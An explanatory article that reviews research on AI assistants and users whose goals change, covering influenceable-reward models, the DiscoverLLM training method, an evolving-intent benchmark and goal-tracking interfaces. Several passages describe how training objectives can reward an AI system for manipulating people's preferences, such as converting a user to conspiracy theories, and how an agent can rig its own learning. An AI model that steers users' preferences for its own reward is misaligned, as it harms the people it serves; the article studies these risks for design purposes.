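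In a variant where robots could choose an option themselves or let the person choose, the trained robots first tried options on the person's behalf, then observed the person's choices, and finally chose the one the person seemed to like best. Robots that assumed the person already knew what they liked didn't follow this sequence.

The people in these studies were all simulated by computer programs. Pandya, Huang and colleagues (2019) paired real people with artificial agents on similar tasks in *Human-AI Learning Performance in Multi-Armed Bandits*. An agent slightly better than the person could make them perform much better, while an agent only as good as the person could make them perform much worse. The quality of the advice was not enough to predict whether it would help.

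In a later review of the bandit paper, *Summarizing and reviewing my earliest ML research paper*, Chan still considers its main result sound, that a robot that ignores a person's learning may prevent that learning. But he worries that the setting is too simple to be interesting and that it isn't obvious how to use the idea in real algorithms. One difficulty, described in *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later*, is that the robot must track its own uncertainty about the person's uncertainty. Chan thinks models of this kind were too hard to apply to large AI systems.

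Even in the bandit, the average payoffs never change, so the user finds out that they like cafés, but seeing cafés can't change how much they like them.

### How the same evidence can support opposite conclusions

Assuming a fixed goal can reverse the conclusion a system draws from a conversation. Suppose that, before the user types anything, the probability that they want a cosy café is 0.3 and the probability that they want a modern one is 0.7. Users who want a cosy café describe it as "modern" with probability 0.2, perhaps because they lack a better word, and those who want a modern one do so with probability 0.9. After seeing some images, users who first wanted a cosy café choose a cosy one with probability 0.9. Those who first wanted a modern café choose a cosy one with probability $c$, which is mainly the chance that the images change their goal.

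One user says "modern" and ends up choosing a cosy café. By Bayes' rule, the probability that this was their goal all along is

$$P(\text{latent}) = \frac{0.3 \times 0.2 \times 0.9}{0.3 \times 0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.7 \times 0.9 \times c} = \frac{0.054}{0.054 + 0.63c}.$$

With $c = 0.2$, this is $0.054/0.18 = 0.30$, so the user's goal probably changed. If the system assumes only a 0.01 chance of change, the result is $0.054/0.0603$, or about 0.90, so the user very probably wanted a cosy café from the start and described it badly. The two explanations are equally likely at $c \approx 0.086$. The user's message and choice are the same in both cases, so the interpretation depends on the value of $c$ that the system assumed before the conversation.

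A designer might hope to estimate $c$ from a large number of logs, but these may not settle it. With $c = 0.2$, the model predicts these shares of users:

| | Chooses cosy | Chooses modern |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for modern | 18% | 51% |
| Asks for cosy | 23% | 8% |

Now suppose that about 45% of users wanted a cosy café all along, that 43% of these called it "modern", and that only 1% of the other users switched. This predicts the same four percentages, apart from rounding. But about 97% of the users who asked for modern and chose cosy would have had a latent goal, compared with 30% under the first set of assumptions. Randomly varying the images would help distinguish the two explanations, because the images should affect how many people switch but not how many arrived wanting a cosy café.

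The mistake also affects later users. A system that attributes nearly every such switch to bad wording will learn that "modern" often means "cosy", and will start showing cafés to people who ask for modern interiors. Some of those people will come to want a café, and the system will count them as further evidence that "modern" often means "cosy".

Alignment researchers call a learning process "rigged" if the learner can push its own conclusions in a chosen direction. According to *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins*, Rohin Shah argued that the best player of the cooperative game can't rig its learning. The game has a true reward function from the start, and a learner that updates correctly can't expect its estimate to move in a particular direction, because if it did, it should already have changed the estimate.

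That holds only if the model is right about how people arrive at their choices. Suppose the system looks only at final choices, and 20% of the users who wanted a modern café switch to a cosy one, but its model assumes that only 1% do. Averaged over all users, the probability it assigns to "wanted a cosy café all along" will rise from 0.30 to 0.42, although exactly 30% of them did. Showing cafés has moved the estimate without giving the system any accurate information about what people originally wanted.

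*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020) shows that an agent in a rigged learning process may choose actions certain to earn it less reward under every goal it considers possible, in order to push its learning towards one of them. The paper's strongest safeguard is an "uninfluenceable" process, in which the agent learns about facts that its own actions can't alter. Designers have to settle a great deal beforehand to build such a process. For example, if the agent learns by asking a parent, they have to define "asking" and "parent" rigorously. The safeguard suits a latent goal, which is already a fact about the person before the system acts. It is less clear what the agent should learn about when the person hasn't formed the goal yet.

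### Allowing the standard to change

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) includes changes of goal in its model, a "dynamic reward Markov decision process" with five components, $\langle \mathcal{S}, \Theta, \mathcal{A}, \mathcal{T}, R_\theta \rangle$.

- $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of states the world can be in, such as which plan the person has.
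- $\Theta$ is the set of "cognitive states" the person can be in. A cognitive state $\theta$ covers anything that affects how they evaluate results, including beliefs and moods as well as preferences.
- $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of actions open to the system, such as showing a luxury plan or delivering a cheap one.
- $\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$ gives the probability of each next state of the world and of the person, so an action can change either.
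- $R_\theta$ is a family of reward functions, one for each cognitive state.

In the cooperative game, $\theta$ is a constant that the robot tries to discover. Here $\theta$ can change from one step to the next, partly because of what the system does. Fourati and colleagues' update rule is similar, but it lets the next goal depend on the whole history, whereas $\mathcal{T}$ uses only the present. A designer can remove much of this difference by including relevant history in the current state.

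Suppose the person initially rates the cheap plan 6 and the luxury plan 2. If they see the luxury plan in detail, their ratings change to 3 and 9. The system can show or withhold the luxury plan, and the person rates only the plan they finally receive.

| What the system does | Rating by the initial standard | Rating by the final standard |
|---|---|---|
| Delivers the cheap plan without showing the luxury one | 6 | 6 |
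| Shows the luxury plan and delivers it | 2 | 9 |
| Shows the luxury plan, then delivers the cheap one | 6 | 3 |

If the initial standard counts, the system should deliver the cheap plan without showing the luxury one, because this beats delivering luxury by 6 to 2. If the final standard counts, it should show and deliver the luxury plan, which wins by 9 to 6. More accurate inference wouldn't resolve this, because the system already has every number. Carroll and colleagues call such a case normatively ambiguous, meaning that no way of acting is best by all the standards the person could come to hold.

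Comparing the 9 with the 6 also assumes that a person who saw the luxury plan, and gave the 9, uses the scale in the same way as one who never saw it, and gave the 6. If seeing marble worktops makes someone more generous with high marks, a 9 afterwards may reflect no more satisfaction than a 6 before.

We also can't tell from the numbers whether the influence was legitimate. Suppose the "luxury" plan costs more because it has room for a wheelchair, and seeing the plan reminds the person that their mother will soon need one. The table would be the same, but most people would now want the system to show the plan. Carroll and colleagues likewise point out that a different story can make the same influence in their own examples look desirable. The ratings don't record why the person changed, which matters for several tests of an unwanted shift.

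### Why fixed-goal training can reward influence

Training that assumes a fixed goal still relies on scores that a person gives at a particular time. If that person's standard changes, the timing of the scores determines which standard the system is trained to meet, even if no designer considered it.

Recommendation systems trained for long-term engagement use clicks as they happen, so each recommendation is scored by the standard the user holds at that moment. In one of Carroll and colleagues' examples, a system can expose a man called Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob initially rates this at −100, but the exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates each further exposure at +100. After three steps the total is +100, so a system that looks at least three steps ahead does best by converting him. The objective doesn't have to mention changing Bob for this to happen, because his taste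 affects the score.

The paper proves a more general result for cases with two standards, where the change is predictable and permanent. If the average long-run reward after the change is higher than the best average available without it, then every optimal way of acting over a long enough period causes the change.

A system that looks only one step ahead isn't necessarily safe. It will choose clickbait, which raises satisfaction now but reduces trust later, while a system that looks further ahead may not. A longer horizon lets a system use slow forms of influence and benefit from them, but it also lets the system account for harms that appear only later.

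Some designers instead learn a person's standard once and then train a system to satisfy it. The person's later opinions no longer count, but the system can still have a reason to influence the person. A therapy chatbot trained this way would keep encouraging unhealthy ways of thinking that its user once endorsed, even after the user had begun to question them. If Bob were already a conspiracy theorist when the designers learned his standard, the system would best satisfy that standard by drawing him back into conspiracy theories whenever he recovered.

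Helping someone meet their initial standard can even turn them against it. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but living as one would make him hate it. Judged by his initial standard, the system does best if it encourages him to become a poet and then keeps him at it, however miserable he is.

These examples are invented and very simple. They show that an objective can reward influence, but they don't show how often trained systems exert it. A system may never discover the rewarded strategy during training.

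To identify influence, Carroll and colleagues compare what happens to the person's standard with what would have happened if the system had done nothing. Let $\xi^\theta = (\theta_0, \ldots, \theta_{H-1})$ be the sequence of standards a person holds over $H$ steps. A system that acts by rule $\pi$ influences the person if

$$P(\xi^\theta \mid \pi) \neq P(\xi^\theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}}),$$

where $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is the rule of doing nothing. This compares whole distributions, so unlike Kanwal and Tran's limit on averages, it detects the system that tosses a coin between cafés and tea houses. The drawback is that the definition treats all influence alike. One useful fact that slightly changes a user's taste counts just as lifelong manipulation does.

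### Eight notions of alignment

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer could give such a system. The table applies them to the kitchen example, assuming that without the system the person would have received the cheap plan from a local shop and kept their initial standard.

| Notion | Which standard counts | Result for the kitchen | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The one the person holds at each moment | Shows and delivers luxury | Rewards changing people so that they are easier to please |
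| Final reward | The one they hold at the end | Shows and delivers luxury | Ignores earlier objections altogether |
| Initial reward | The one they hold at the start | Delivers cheap, but may show luxury first | Locks in old standards, or leaves the later person miserable |
| Natural shifts reward | The ones they would have held without the system | Delivers cheap, but may show luxury first | Gives up on improving standards, and can still reward influence |
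| Constrained real-time reward | The one held at each moment, provided the system leaves the course of their standards unchanged | Delivers cheap and keeps luxury back | May allow little more than doing nothing |
| Myopic reward | The current one, looking one step ahead | Has no reason to show luxury or to keep it back | Chooses clickbait, and is worse at long tasks |
| Privileged reward | One that the designer considers correct | Depends on the designer's choice | Someone has to choose, and serving that standard may push people away from it |
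| ParetoUD | All the standards the person could come to hold | Delivers cheap | May allow only doing nothing |

Real-time reward and final reward give the same result for the kitchen because the person rates only one plan, at the end. They give different results for Bob because real-time reward includes his first reaction, which counts against converting him. Final reward excludes that reaction, so converting him yields a net gain in a single step.

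The kitchen example also shows a weakness in the third and fourth notions. Under both, the cheap plan scores 6 whether or not the person has seen the luxury one. A system could therefore show someone the luxury plan, deliver the cheap one and leave them with a plan they now rate 3, without lowering its own score. By Carroll and colleagues' definition, the system has no incentive to influence the person here, because it can do equally well without changing their standard, but nothing in the objective stops it from changing that standard.

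ParetoUD, the researchers' own proposal, is meant to allow good influence without anyone having to decide which standard is right. "UD" stands for unambiguous desirability, which requires that what the system does be at least as good as doing nothing by every standard the person could come to hold. Among the options that meet this requirement, the system must choose one that is Pareto efficient, meaning that no other such option is better by one standard and at least as good by all the rest.

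In the kitchen example, doing nothing scores 6 by the initial standard and 3 by the changed one. The luxury plan scores 2 and 9, so it fails because it is worse than doing nothing by the initial standard. If the person would instead have no plan without the system, and both standards rate that outcome at 0, both plans pass. Neither is better by both standards, so both are also Pareto efficient, and the rule gives no basis for choosing between them. The result therefore depends heavily on what would have happened without the system, and in this second case the designer still has the original problem.

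Requiring an action to be acceptable by every standard a person could come to hold is also very strict. Bob's views after he becomes a conspiracy theorist count as much as his views before, although many people would think the conspiracy theorist is badly placed to judge. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that doing nothing is often the only option that meets this requirement, and suggest that designers might then ask whether to build the system at all.

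This pessimism depends partly on what the model can express. Its reward functions rate what happens in the world, and can't directly rate a change from one standard to another. But a person who says "show me the luxury plan, but don't try to sell it to me" has a preference about how their goals should develop. The researchers list the model's inability to express such preferences directly as a limitation, along with the difficulty of defining "doing nothing" for a system. They also assume that the designer already knows how people's standards change. A real system would have to estimate this, and would face the same problem as the system that had to choose a value for $c$.

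### Constraints instead of a single objective

The five conditions that Kanwal and Tran propose don't require a designer to pick one standard. Some resemble relaxed versions of the eight notions. Bounded influence is a looser form of constrained real-time reward. Reflective endorsement uses the final standard, as final reward does, but only to rule out strong regret.

Tolerances could make the approach less rigid than ParetoUD. A system could show the luxury kitchen if this changed the person's standard only a little, or if they were unlikely to regret it. But someone still has to choose the numerical tolerances, and that means deciding how much weight to give the person's earlier and later standards.

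Kanwal and Tran also divide a person's preferences into four layers: immediate wants, practical goals, identity and values. Carroll and colleagues' $\theta$ can contain all of these but doesn't separate them. With separate layers, a system could represent the kitchen customer as someone who now wants marble but still plans to finish before a baby arrives and still dislikes debt. The new rating of 9 would then describe only one layer, and the system would have a reason to mention the loan repayments before delivering the plan. But a change in one layer can affect another. Someone who borrows to pay for the marble may later decide that debt was never much to worry about.

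## How assistants are trained and instructed to handle changing goals

Developers mostly train assistants by rewarding complete answers to single requests, which assumes that the request already contains everything that matters. An assistant trained this way would answer a request for "a modern coffee shop" with its best picture of one. CollabLLM, a version of the small open model Llama-3.1-8B, learned to ask follow-up questions instead. Its training used simulated users who knew exactly what they wanted but left some of it unsaid, so a good question was enough to reveal the rest.

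DiscoverLLM (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) is a method for training assistants to help people who don't yet know what they want, and so can't answer a question about it. The paper describes a person who asks for an essay about a hard lesson, then for "a unique tone". The assistant asks what kind of tone, and the person doesn't know. They find a very emotional draft too much and a toned-down one too distant. After several more drafts, they realise that they want an essay that is revealing but restrained.

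### A simulated user with a tree of intents

Researchers can't directly observe whether a reply helped a real user work out what they want, so DiscoverLLM trains on simulated users whose wishes the researchers know in full. Each wish, or "intent", is a requirement in a tree that runs from broad to specific. For example, "includes an animal" might be at the top, with "includes a pet" below it, and both "includes a cat" and "takes place indoors" below that.

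The simulated user starts with only a few of the top intents. Let $I_t$ be the set they have discovered by turn $t$, and $\mathcal{R}(I_t)$ the undiscovered intents directly below those. Let $E_t$ be the members of $\mathcal{R}(I_t)$ that the assistant's reply $r_t$ either satisfies or asks about directly. The user discovers all of these and forgets nothing, so

$$I_{t+1} = I_t \cup E_t.$$

A user who has discovered the intent "pet" but not the more specific "cat" can discover "cat" from a story with a cat in it. Before then, they can't answer "what type of pet?" because the rules forbid them from naming an intent they haven't discovered.

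A reply can also help by offering alternatives related to the intent, such as a dog and a rabbit when the intent is "cat". Each alternative adds 0.25 to a score. The simulator draws a random threshold between 0 and 1 for each intent. If the score exceeds the threshold, the intent moves from undiscovered to "emerging", or from emerging to discovered. If not, the threshold falls by the score. For example, if the threshold for "cat" is 0.6, the dog and the rabbit score only 0.5, but they lower the threshold to 0.1. A hamster in the next reply scores 0.25, which is enough to make "cat" emerge. The user can then hint at something like "a smaller, more domestic animal".

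Claude Sonnet 4.5 built the trees from existing stories, news articles and drawings. It listed the requirements each piece met, then made the list more general step by step, which produced an average of about 27 intents per piece. Crowdworkers checked 314 links between a broader intent and a narrower one, and judged that in 86% of them both intents concerned the same aspect of the work. A second model, Gemini 3 Flash, wrote the simulated user's messages and judged which intents each reply had touched on.

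### One point for each discovery

The assistant's reward for a reply is the number of intents the user newly discovers, minus a penalty for length:

$$R(r_t) = |I_{t+1}| - |I_t| - \min\big(\lambda \cdot \max(0,\ \text{tokens}(r_t) - \tau),\ 1\big).$$

For most of the training, $\tau$ was 250 tokens and $\lambda$ was 0.001. A 650-token reply that uncovers two intents receives a reward of $2 - 0.4 = 1.6$. Because the penalty never exceeds 1, a long list of options receives a higher reward than a short reply whenever it uncovers at least two more intents.

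To produce training data, Kim, Lee and colleagues had two larger models, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1, each write a reply at every turn, and kept the reply with the higher reward. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B and another small open model, Qwen3-8B, first to imitate the better conversations and then to prefer the better of two replies. In a final stage, they trained Qwen with reinforcement learning, rewarding it directly for replies it wrote itself.

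The table shows discovery scores from five-turn conversations with new simulated users. A score is the percentage of intents discovered, excluding those that every model or no model discovered. "Instructed" means the untrained model received a written instruction to help users discover what they want. The DiscoverLLM models received the same instruction. The DiscoverLLM figures are for Llama after two training stages and Qwen after all three.

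| Model and task | Untrained | Instructed | CollabLLM | DiscoverLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, stories | 38.2 | 37.7 | 37.3 | 42.4 |
| Llama, articles | 49.1 | 43.6 | 45.8 | 49.0 |
| Llama, drawings | 45.6 | 40.0 | 43.0 | 51.6 |
| Qwen, stories | 35.2 | 39.0 | – | 45.2 |
| Qwen, articles | 40.7 | 41.3 | – | 48.2 |
| Qwen, drawings | 47.0 | 47.0 | – | 48.7 |

The gains are modest, and Llama showed none on articles. The paper's headline figure of over 10% is a relative improvement, and it compares the best DiscoverLLM variant for each task with the best alternative, which slightly favors the method. Discovering more intents also didn't reliably lead to better work. In story writing, the Llama model in the table satisfied 28.4% of the most specific intents in its final story, compared with 30.0% for the untrained model.

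The instruction alone had opposite effects on the two models. Llama mainly asked questions that the simulated users couldn't answer, whereas Qwen offered concrete options. A developer who writes "help the user work out what they want" into an assistant's instructions may therefore get either behaviour. Training can also make a model explore goals for too long. After the imitation stage alone, Qwen kept offering options or asking questions when it should have been finishing a draft.

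CollabLLM scored low partly because it asks questions and the test doesn't allow the simulated users to know the answers. Kim, Lee and colleagues therefore also ran a test with CollabLLM's own kind of simulated user, who has a complete article in mind. On a measure of how closely the final text matched that article, DiscoverLLM scored 0.274, CollabLLM 0.214 and untrained Llama 0.239. This is better evidence for the method, because it shows that learning to offer options didn't make the model worse with people who already have a goal in mind.

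### Seventy-five people writing with it

The researchers then had 75 crowdworkers write a story, poem or personal essay with untrained Qwen, instructed Qwen or DiscoverLLM. Each person exchanged at least eight messages with the assistant. With DiscoverLLM, 84% rated the interaction 8 or higher out of 10, compared with 80% for the untrained model and 72% for the instructed one. If the groups were equal in size, those percentages correspond to 21, 20 and 18 people out of 25, so DiscoverLLM's lead over the untrained model is one person. People using DiscoverLLM were also satisfied earlier in the conversation, and the time they took varied less. The study didn't include CollabLLM.

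Some participants said that DiscoverLLM "anticipated what I was thinking" or "knew my needs". Others found its options overwhelming or rather standardised, and one complained that it removed an idea entirely when asked to adjust it. The favourable comments could mean that the assistant uncovered latent goals, or that people adopted one of its suggestions and then felt they had wanted it all along, as participants in the choice-blindness experiments did with photographs they hadn't chosen.

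### What the reward can't register

DiscoverLLM's simulated users never abandon an intent, and they discover only intents that were in the tree from the start. Kim, Lee and colleagues state both assumptions. They write that they model "discovery rather than construction" and that a real assistant would have more influence over people who start with no direction.

These assumptions determine what the training can teach. Suppose a real user who wants a story about a pet would settle on a cat if they saw cats first and on a dog if they saw dogs first. The simulator has to assign this user one of the two preferences, and if the tree contains a cat, even a story about a dog moves the simulated user closer to wanting a cat. A real person who reads a good story about a dog may want a dog instead. The simulator can't represent that change, and so can't reward or punish it.

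Because nothing the assistant does can change the tree, it gains nothing by persuading the user to want something easier to deliver. The systems in Carroll and colleagues' examples had that incentive, since their users' standards could shift. But the reward doesn't teach the assistant to avoid steering the user either. Suppose the coffee-shop user has no view about the light, and an assistant shows three versions, all at dusk. A real user might settle on dusk because they saw no alternative. In the simulator, the same reply earns a point if dusk is in the tree and at most some progress towards another intent if it isn't, and leaving out a morning version doesn't affect the score in either case.

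DiscoverLLM learns to offer a few concrete options when the user is vague. This habit is therefore safest with people who have latent goals, and it has the most influence on people who don't. Assistants in the CoTrace simulations also supplied the largest share of requirements when requests were vague. The choice of options matters more for users without latent goals, and Kim, Lee and colleagues report that the options their models offered often lacked variety.

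The researchers did check their assumption that people don't go back on an intent. A language model flagged possible reversals in the 75 conversations, and the researchers confirmed reversals in only four (5.3%), including a switch from free verse to rhyme. With so few conversations, the true rate could be from about 2% to 13%, and the count leaves out any reversals the language model missed. They also looked only for messages that contradicted an earlier one. If a writer had no setting in mind and took the first of three they were offered, that choice would not contradict anything earlier, although three other settings might have led to a different story.

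The safety tests measured whether the trained models were more willing to produce harmful or toxic content, and found almost no change. An assistant could pass all of these tests and still narrow every user's story to the same few settings.

The same setup could test whether an assistant steers users. Each simulated user would have two or more trees that they could equally well grow into, and the options they saw would determine which one they followed. Researchers could then compare what the user ended up with across several runs. An assistant that showed cats and dogs side by side would leave the choice to the user, while one that showed only cats would make it for them. The current reward would score both assistants the same if the user discovered the same number of intents. A penalty for results that vary between runs would separate them, but it would also discourage harmless differences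 of taste, and someone would have to decide how large to make it.

### Keeping up with a request that changes

An assistant also has to notice when the user wants something new. Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, test this by taking tasks that already have a checkable answer and spreading them over a conversation. The last message always leaves the assistant with the original task. The researchers work backwards from there to write the earlier messages, using three kinds of change:

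- The user reveals a detail, for example that they are vegan.
- The user revises one, for example by moving the search for a restaurant from New York to Brooklyn.
- The user switches to a related task, for example from finding a restaurant to booking it.

In the main test, each kind of change happens twice, for a total of up to seven messages. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved when the models received everything at once and when the request evolved. The tasks are school maths problems, database queries, searches for hard-to-find facts, and repairs to real software.

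| Model | Maths | Database | Search | Software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.1 | 98.0 → 82.0 | 72 → 66 | 49 → 34 | 72 → 0 |
| GPT 5.2 | 99.0 → 83.0 | 77 → 61 | 53 → 50 | 80 → 62 |
| GPT 5.5 | 99.0 → 80.5 | 80 → 71 | 65 → 57 | 86 → 80 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.0 → 82.0 | 75 → 72 | 51 → 40 | 86 → 84 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 96.5 → 79.5 | 75 → 68 | 55 → 52 | 86 → 72 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 96.5 → 78.5 | 76 → 53 | 36 → 15 | 76 → 76 |

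All nine models in the study scored lower on nearly every kind of task. The size of the drop on software tasks is hard to interpret. GPT 5.1 fell to zero largely because it used up its 100 tool calls per message, mostly on searching through files. Grok 4.20 and Mistral Large 3 also scored zero. Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V3.2 were allowed 200 calls, so the software scores aren't directly comparable across models. There were also only 50 software tasks, so each one counts for two percentage points.

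Progress across the three GPT models seems to have been uneven. From GPT 5.1 to GPT 5.5, scores on evolving requests rose from 34% to 57% in search and from 0% to 80% in software. They didn't rise in maths, although the models almost always solve the same problems when given each one in full.

In maths, models did worst when the user switched tasks. When both changes were of the same type, GPT 5.5 solved 96.0% of problems after two reveals, 97.0% after two revisions and 87.5% after two switches. Models usually handled a switch well when it was the last change. They did worse when the user then revealed or revised something, which required them to combine what still held from before the switch with what had changed since.

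Some of these failures occur because the model misunderstands what the user currently wants. When the researchers asked GPT 5.1 to state the user's current request at the end of each turn, it was right 98% of the time after two reveals but only 82% of the time after two switches. Other failures occur even when the current goal is spelled out, apparently because remnants of the old conversation get in the way. GPT 5.5 solved 80% of the database tasks when it received each task all at once, but only 65% when the tasks involved switches. Adding a correct summary of everything the user had asked for so far to each message raised the latter figure to 75%. A standing instruction to reread the conversation before answering also helped, but less than the summary did.

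This benchmark tests whether an assistant can follow a change in what the user asks for, not what caused the change. Tack and colleagues fix the final request in advance, so the user moves to Brooklyn regardless of what the assistant has said about New York. Many of the switches also aren't changes of mind, since someone who finds a restaurant and then books it is continuing the same plan. For the coffee-shop user, a good score would mean that the assistant stops drawing steel stools once the user has asked for a neighbourhood café. That is useful, and the scores show that assistants don't always do it.

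But the benchmark checks only the final answer, so an assistant could also get a perfect score if it followed the retired teacher from her history of the street to a page of anecdotes without comment. It would not score any higher for pointing out that all its drafts had been short and asking whether she still wanted the longer history. If developers trained on such scores alone, they would get assistants that follow every change without questioning it.

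### Letting people see what the assistant thinks they want

The summary that helped GPT 5.5 was correct because the researchers wrote the goals themselves. In ordinary use, the assistant has to compile the summary, and the user is the best person to correct it. Several groups have built or proposed interfaces that show users the assistant's understanding of their goal.

*OnGoal* (Coscia, Guo and colleagues, 2025) presents a chat interface that lists the user's goals beside the conversation. After each message, a language model picks out new questions, requests, offers or suggestions and merges them into the existing list by combining similar goals, replacing outdated ones or keeping both old and new. It then marks whether the assistant's reply confirms, contradicts or ignores each goal. A timeline shows all of this from the first message on. Users can lock a goal so that it isn't replaced,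 or restore one lost in a merge.

For the coffee-shop user, the timeline would show "warm neighbourhood café" replacing "modern coffee shop" after, say, the third image. The user could then decide whether they had meant to give up the modern interior. But OnGoal takes goals only from what the user types, so it would record the change without linking it to the image that prompted it.

The researchers compared OnGoal with a plainer chat interface in a study with 20 people, ten using each. Everyone had to write an article that satisfied two imaginary bosses with conflicting demands, such as formal language for one and conversational for the other. OnGoal's users reported less mental demand (2.7 against 3.9 on a five-point scale) and less effort in reviewing their progress (2.0 against 3.2). According to the paper's abstract, they also spent less time, but the averages for reading, evaluating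 and reviewing add up to about 115 seconds with OnGoal and 116 without it, because OnGoal's users spent less time reading but more time checking.

The study doesn't show whether OnGoal helps people whose goals change, because the six goals were fixed and the researchers switched off the buttons for locking and restoring them. It does show that a display of goals can influence the person looking at it. One participant judged that a goal had not been met, then changed their mind after reading the system's explanation. Another felt that the display had introduced a right and a wrong into the writing, and said, "I was fighting the LLM for what I wanted". Users rated the accuracy of the system's evaluations at only 2.9 out of 5 on average, so some of that influence will have come from wrong evaluations.

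### Goals inferred from the screen

An assistant can also guess the goal before the user has typed anything. *Just-In-Time Objectives* (Lam, Shaikh and colleagues, 2026) presents Poppins, a browser extension that infers the user's current goal from what is on their screen, such as "clarify the abstract's research contribution". It gives each candidate objective a weight from 1 to 10 and picks the highest-weighted one. It then uses that objective both to generate help and to choose among the results. The help may be feedback from a simulated expert or a small piece of software made for the task.

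People generally thought the inferred objectives were accurate. In a study of 205 people and 410 samples of their own work, participants rated the objectives' accuracy at 1.92 on average, on a scale from −3 to +3, and preferred output based on these objectives to ordinary output in 66–71% of comparisons. In hour-long sessions, 17 people used Poppins on their own writing and rated its output significantly higher than that of a standard chat tool.

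Those accuracy ratings have the same weakness as Bond and colleagues' master list. Someone who reads "strengthen the narrative argument" next to their own draft will rate it as accurate whether they already had that goal or adopted it when they read it. The inferred objective is itself a proposal, and the person sees it before they have stated any goal to compare it with.

Users can switch objectives, edit them, add their own or delete them, which gives them more direct control than a chat window does. By default, though, Poppins pursues the top-ranked objective. In one of the paper's illustrations, it infers that a researcher wants to "enhance technical clarity" (weight 9) or "strengthen evaluation presentation" (weight 8), and continues with the first. A one-point difference in a model's estimate determines what kind of help the researcher sees, and perhaps what they work on next. Poppins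 also works from a single snapshot of the screen, so it has no record of what the researcher was pursuing an hour ago and can't show them that their goal has changed.

### Keeping a history

Molinaro and colleagues propose a layer of goals that would keep such a record across tasks and sessions. It would store each goal with answers to seven questions (what, who, who else, when, where, why and how), its status and a history of revisions. Goals the person has set or endorsed would look different from goals the system has inferred, and an inferred goal wouldn't automatically gain the same standing. When the system's interpretation of a goal strongly affects what it does, the person should be able to see and correct that interpretation.

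The answer to "why" would be especially useful when a goal changes. If the record showed that the coffee-shop image was for a leaflet to attract local people, the assistant could check new requests against that purpose. It could accept the café without comment but speak up if the user started asking for pictures aimed at office workers. If the record showed that the teacher wanted to find out whether she could still do serious research, the assistant would have a reason to mention that the anecdotes didn't involve any.

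Molinaro and colleagues want the record to distinguish what the user has put into words from what the system has proposed, but this would still not show how a goal came about. The coffee-shop user typed "warm, quiet neighbourhood café" themselves, so the record would count it as the user's own goal, even if an image gave them the idea. To capture any such influence, the system would also have to store what was on the screen just before the user typed, and perhaps what else it could have shown.

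Molinaro and colleagues raise two problems with a record like this. People won't want to approve every small revision, so the system will have to make some of them on its own. An employee's manager could also be very interested in a history of what the employee wanted and gave up. The paper proposes the record but doesn't study whether people would keep it up to date or look at it before changing course.

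Peng, Mackay and Koch (2026), in *Design Generative AI for Practitioners*, warn of a related problem for designers working with images. Repeated rounds of generation often move away from the designer's original intention, and each round can overwrite the one before. Their tool DesignTrace arranges the versions in a branching diagram, so a designer can see how they are related and start a new branch from an earlier one. The coffee-shop user could develop the modern interior and the café side by side, then choose between two finished pictures instead of a finished café and an abandoned sketch.

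| Approach | What the user can see | What the user can change or undo | What people have tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| OnGoal | Goals taken from their messages, and whether each reply met them | Lock, complete or restore a goal | Reviewing six fixed goals, with those controls switched off |
| Just-in-time objectives | The goal inferred from their screen | Select, edit, add or delete an objective | Accuracy of the objectives and quality of the results |
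| Goal layer | Goals, their purposes, their source and their history | Revise or endorse a goal | Nothing yet |
| DesignTrace | Earlier versions and how they are related | Go back, or branch from an earlier version | No results in the position paper |

The best design for someone whose goal may be changing would probably combine these. OnGoal's merging step could detect that "modern" has gone, and a branching diagram could keep the modern version while the user tries the café. The interface might then show both and identify the picture that came just before the change. Such notices would have to be rare enough that people still read them. They would also need careful wording, since OnGoal's participants sometimes adopted the system's view of their work after reading its explanation. A notice could simply state a fact, such as "You dropped 'modern' after the third image," because asking "Do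 you still want the modern version?" may make some users feel that they should.
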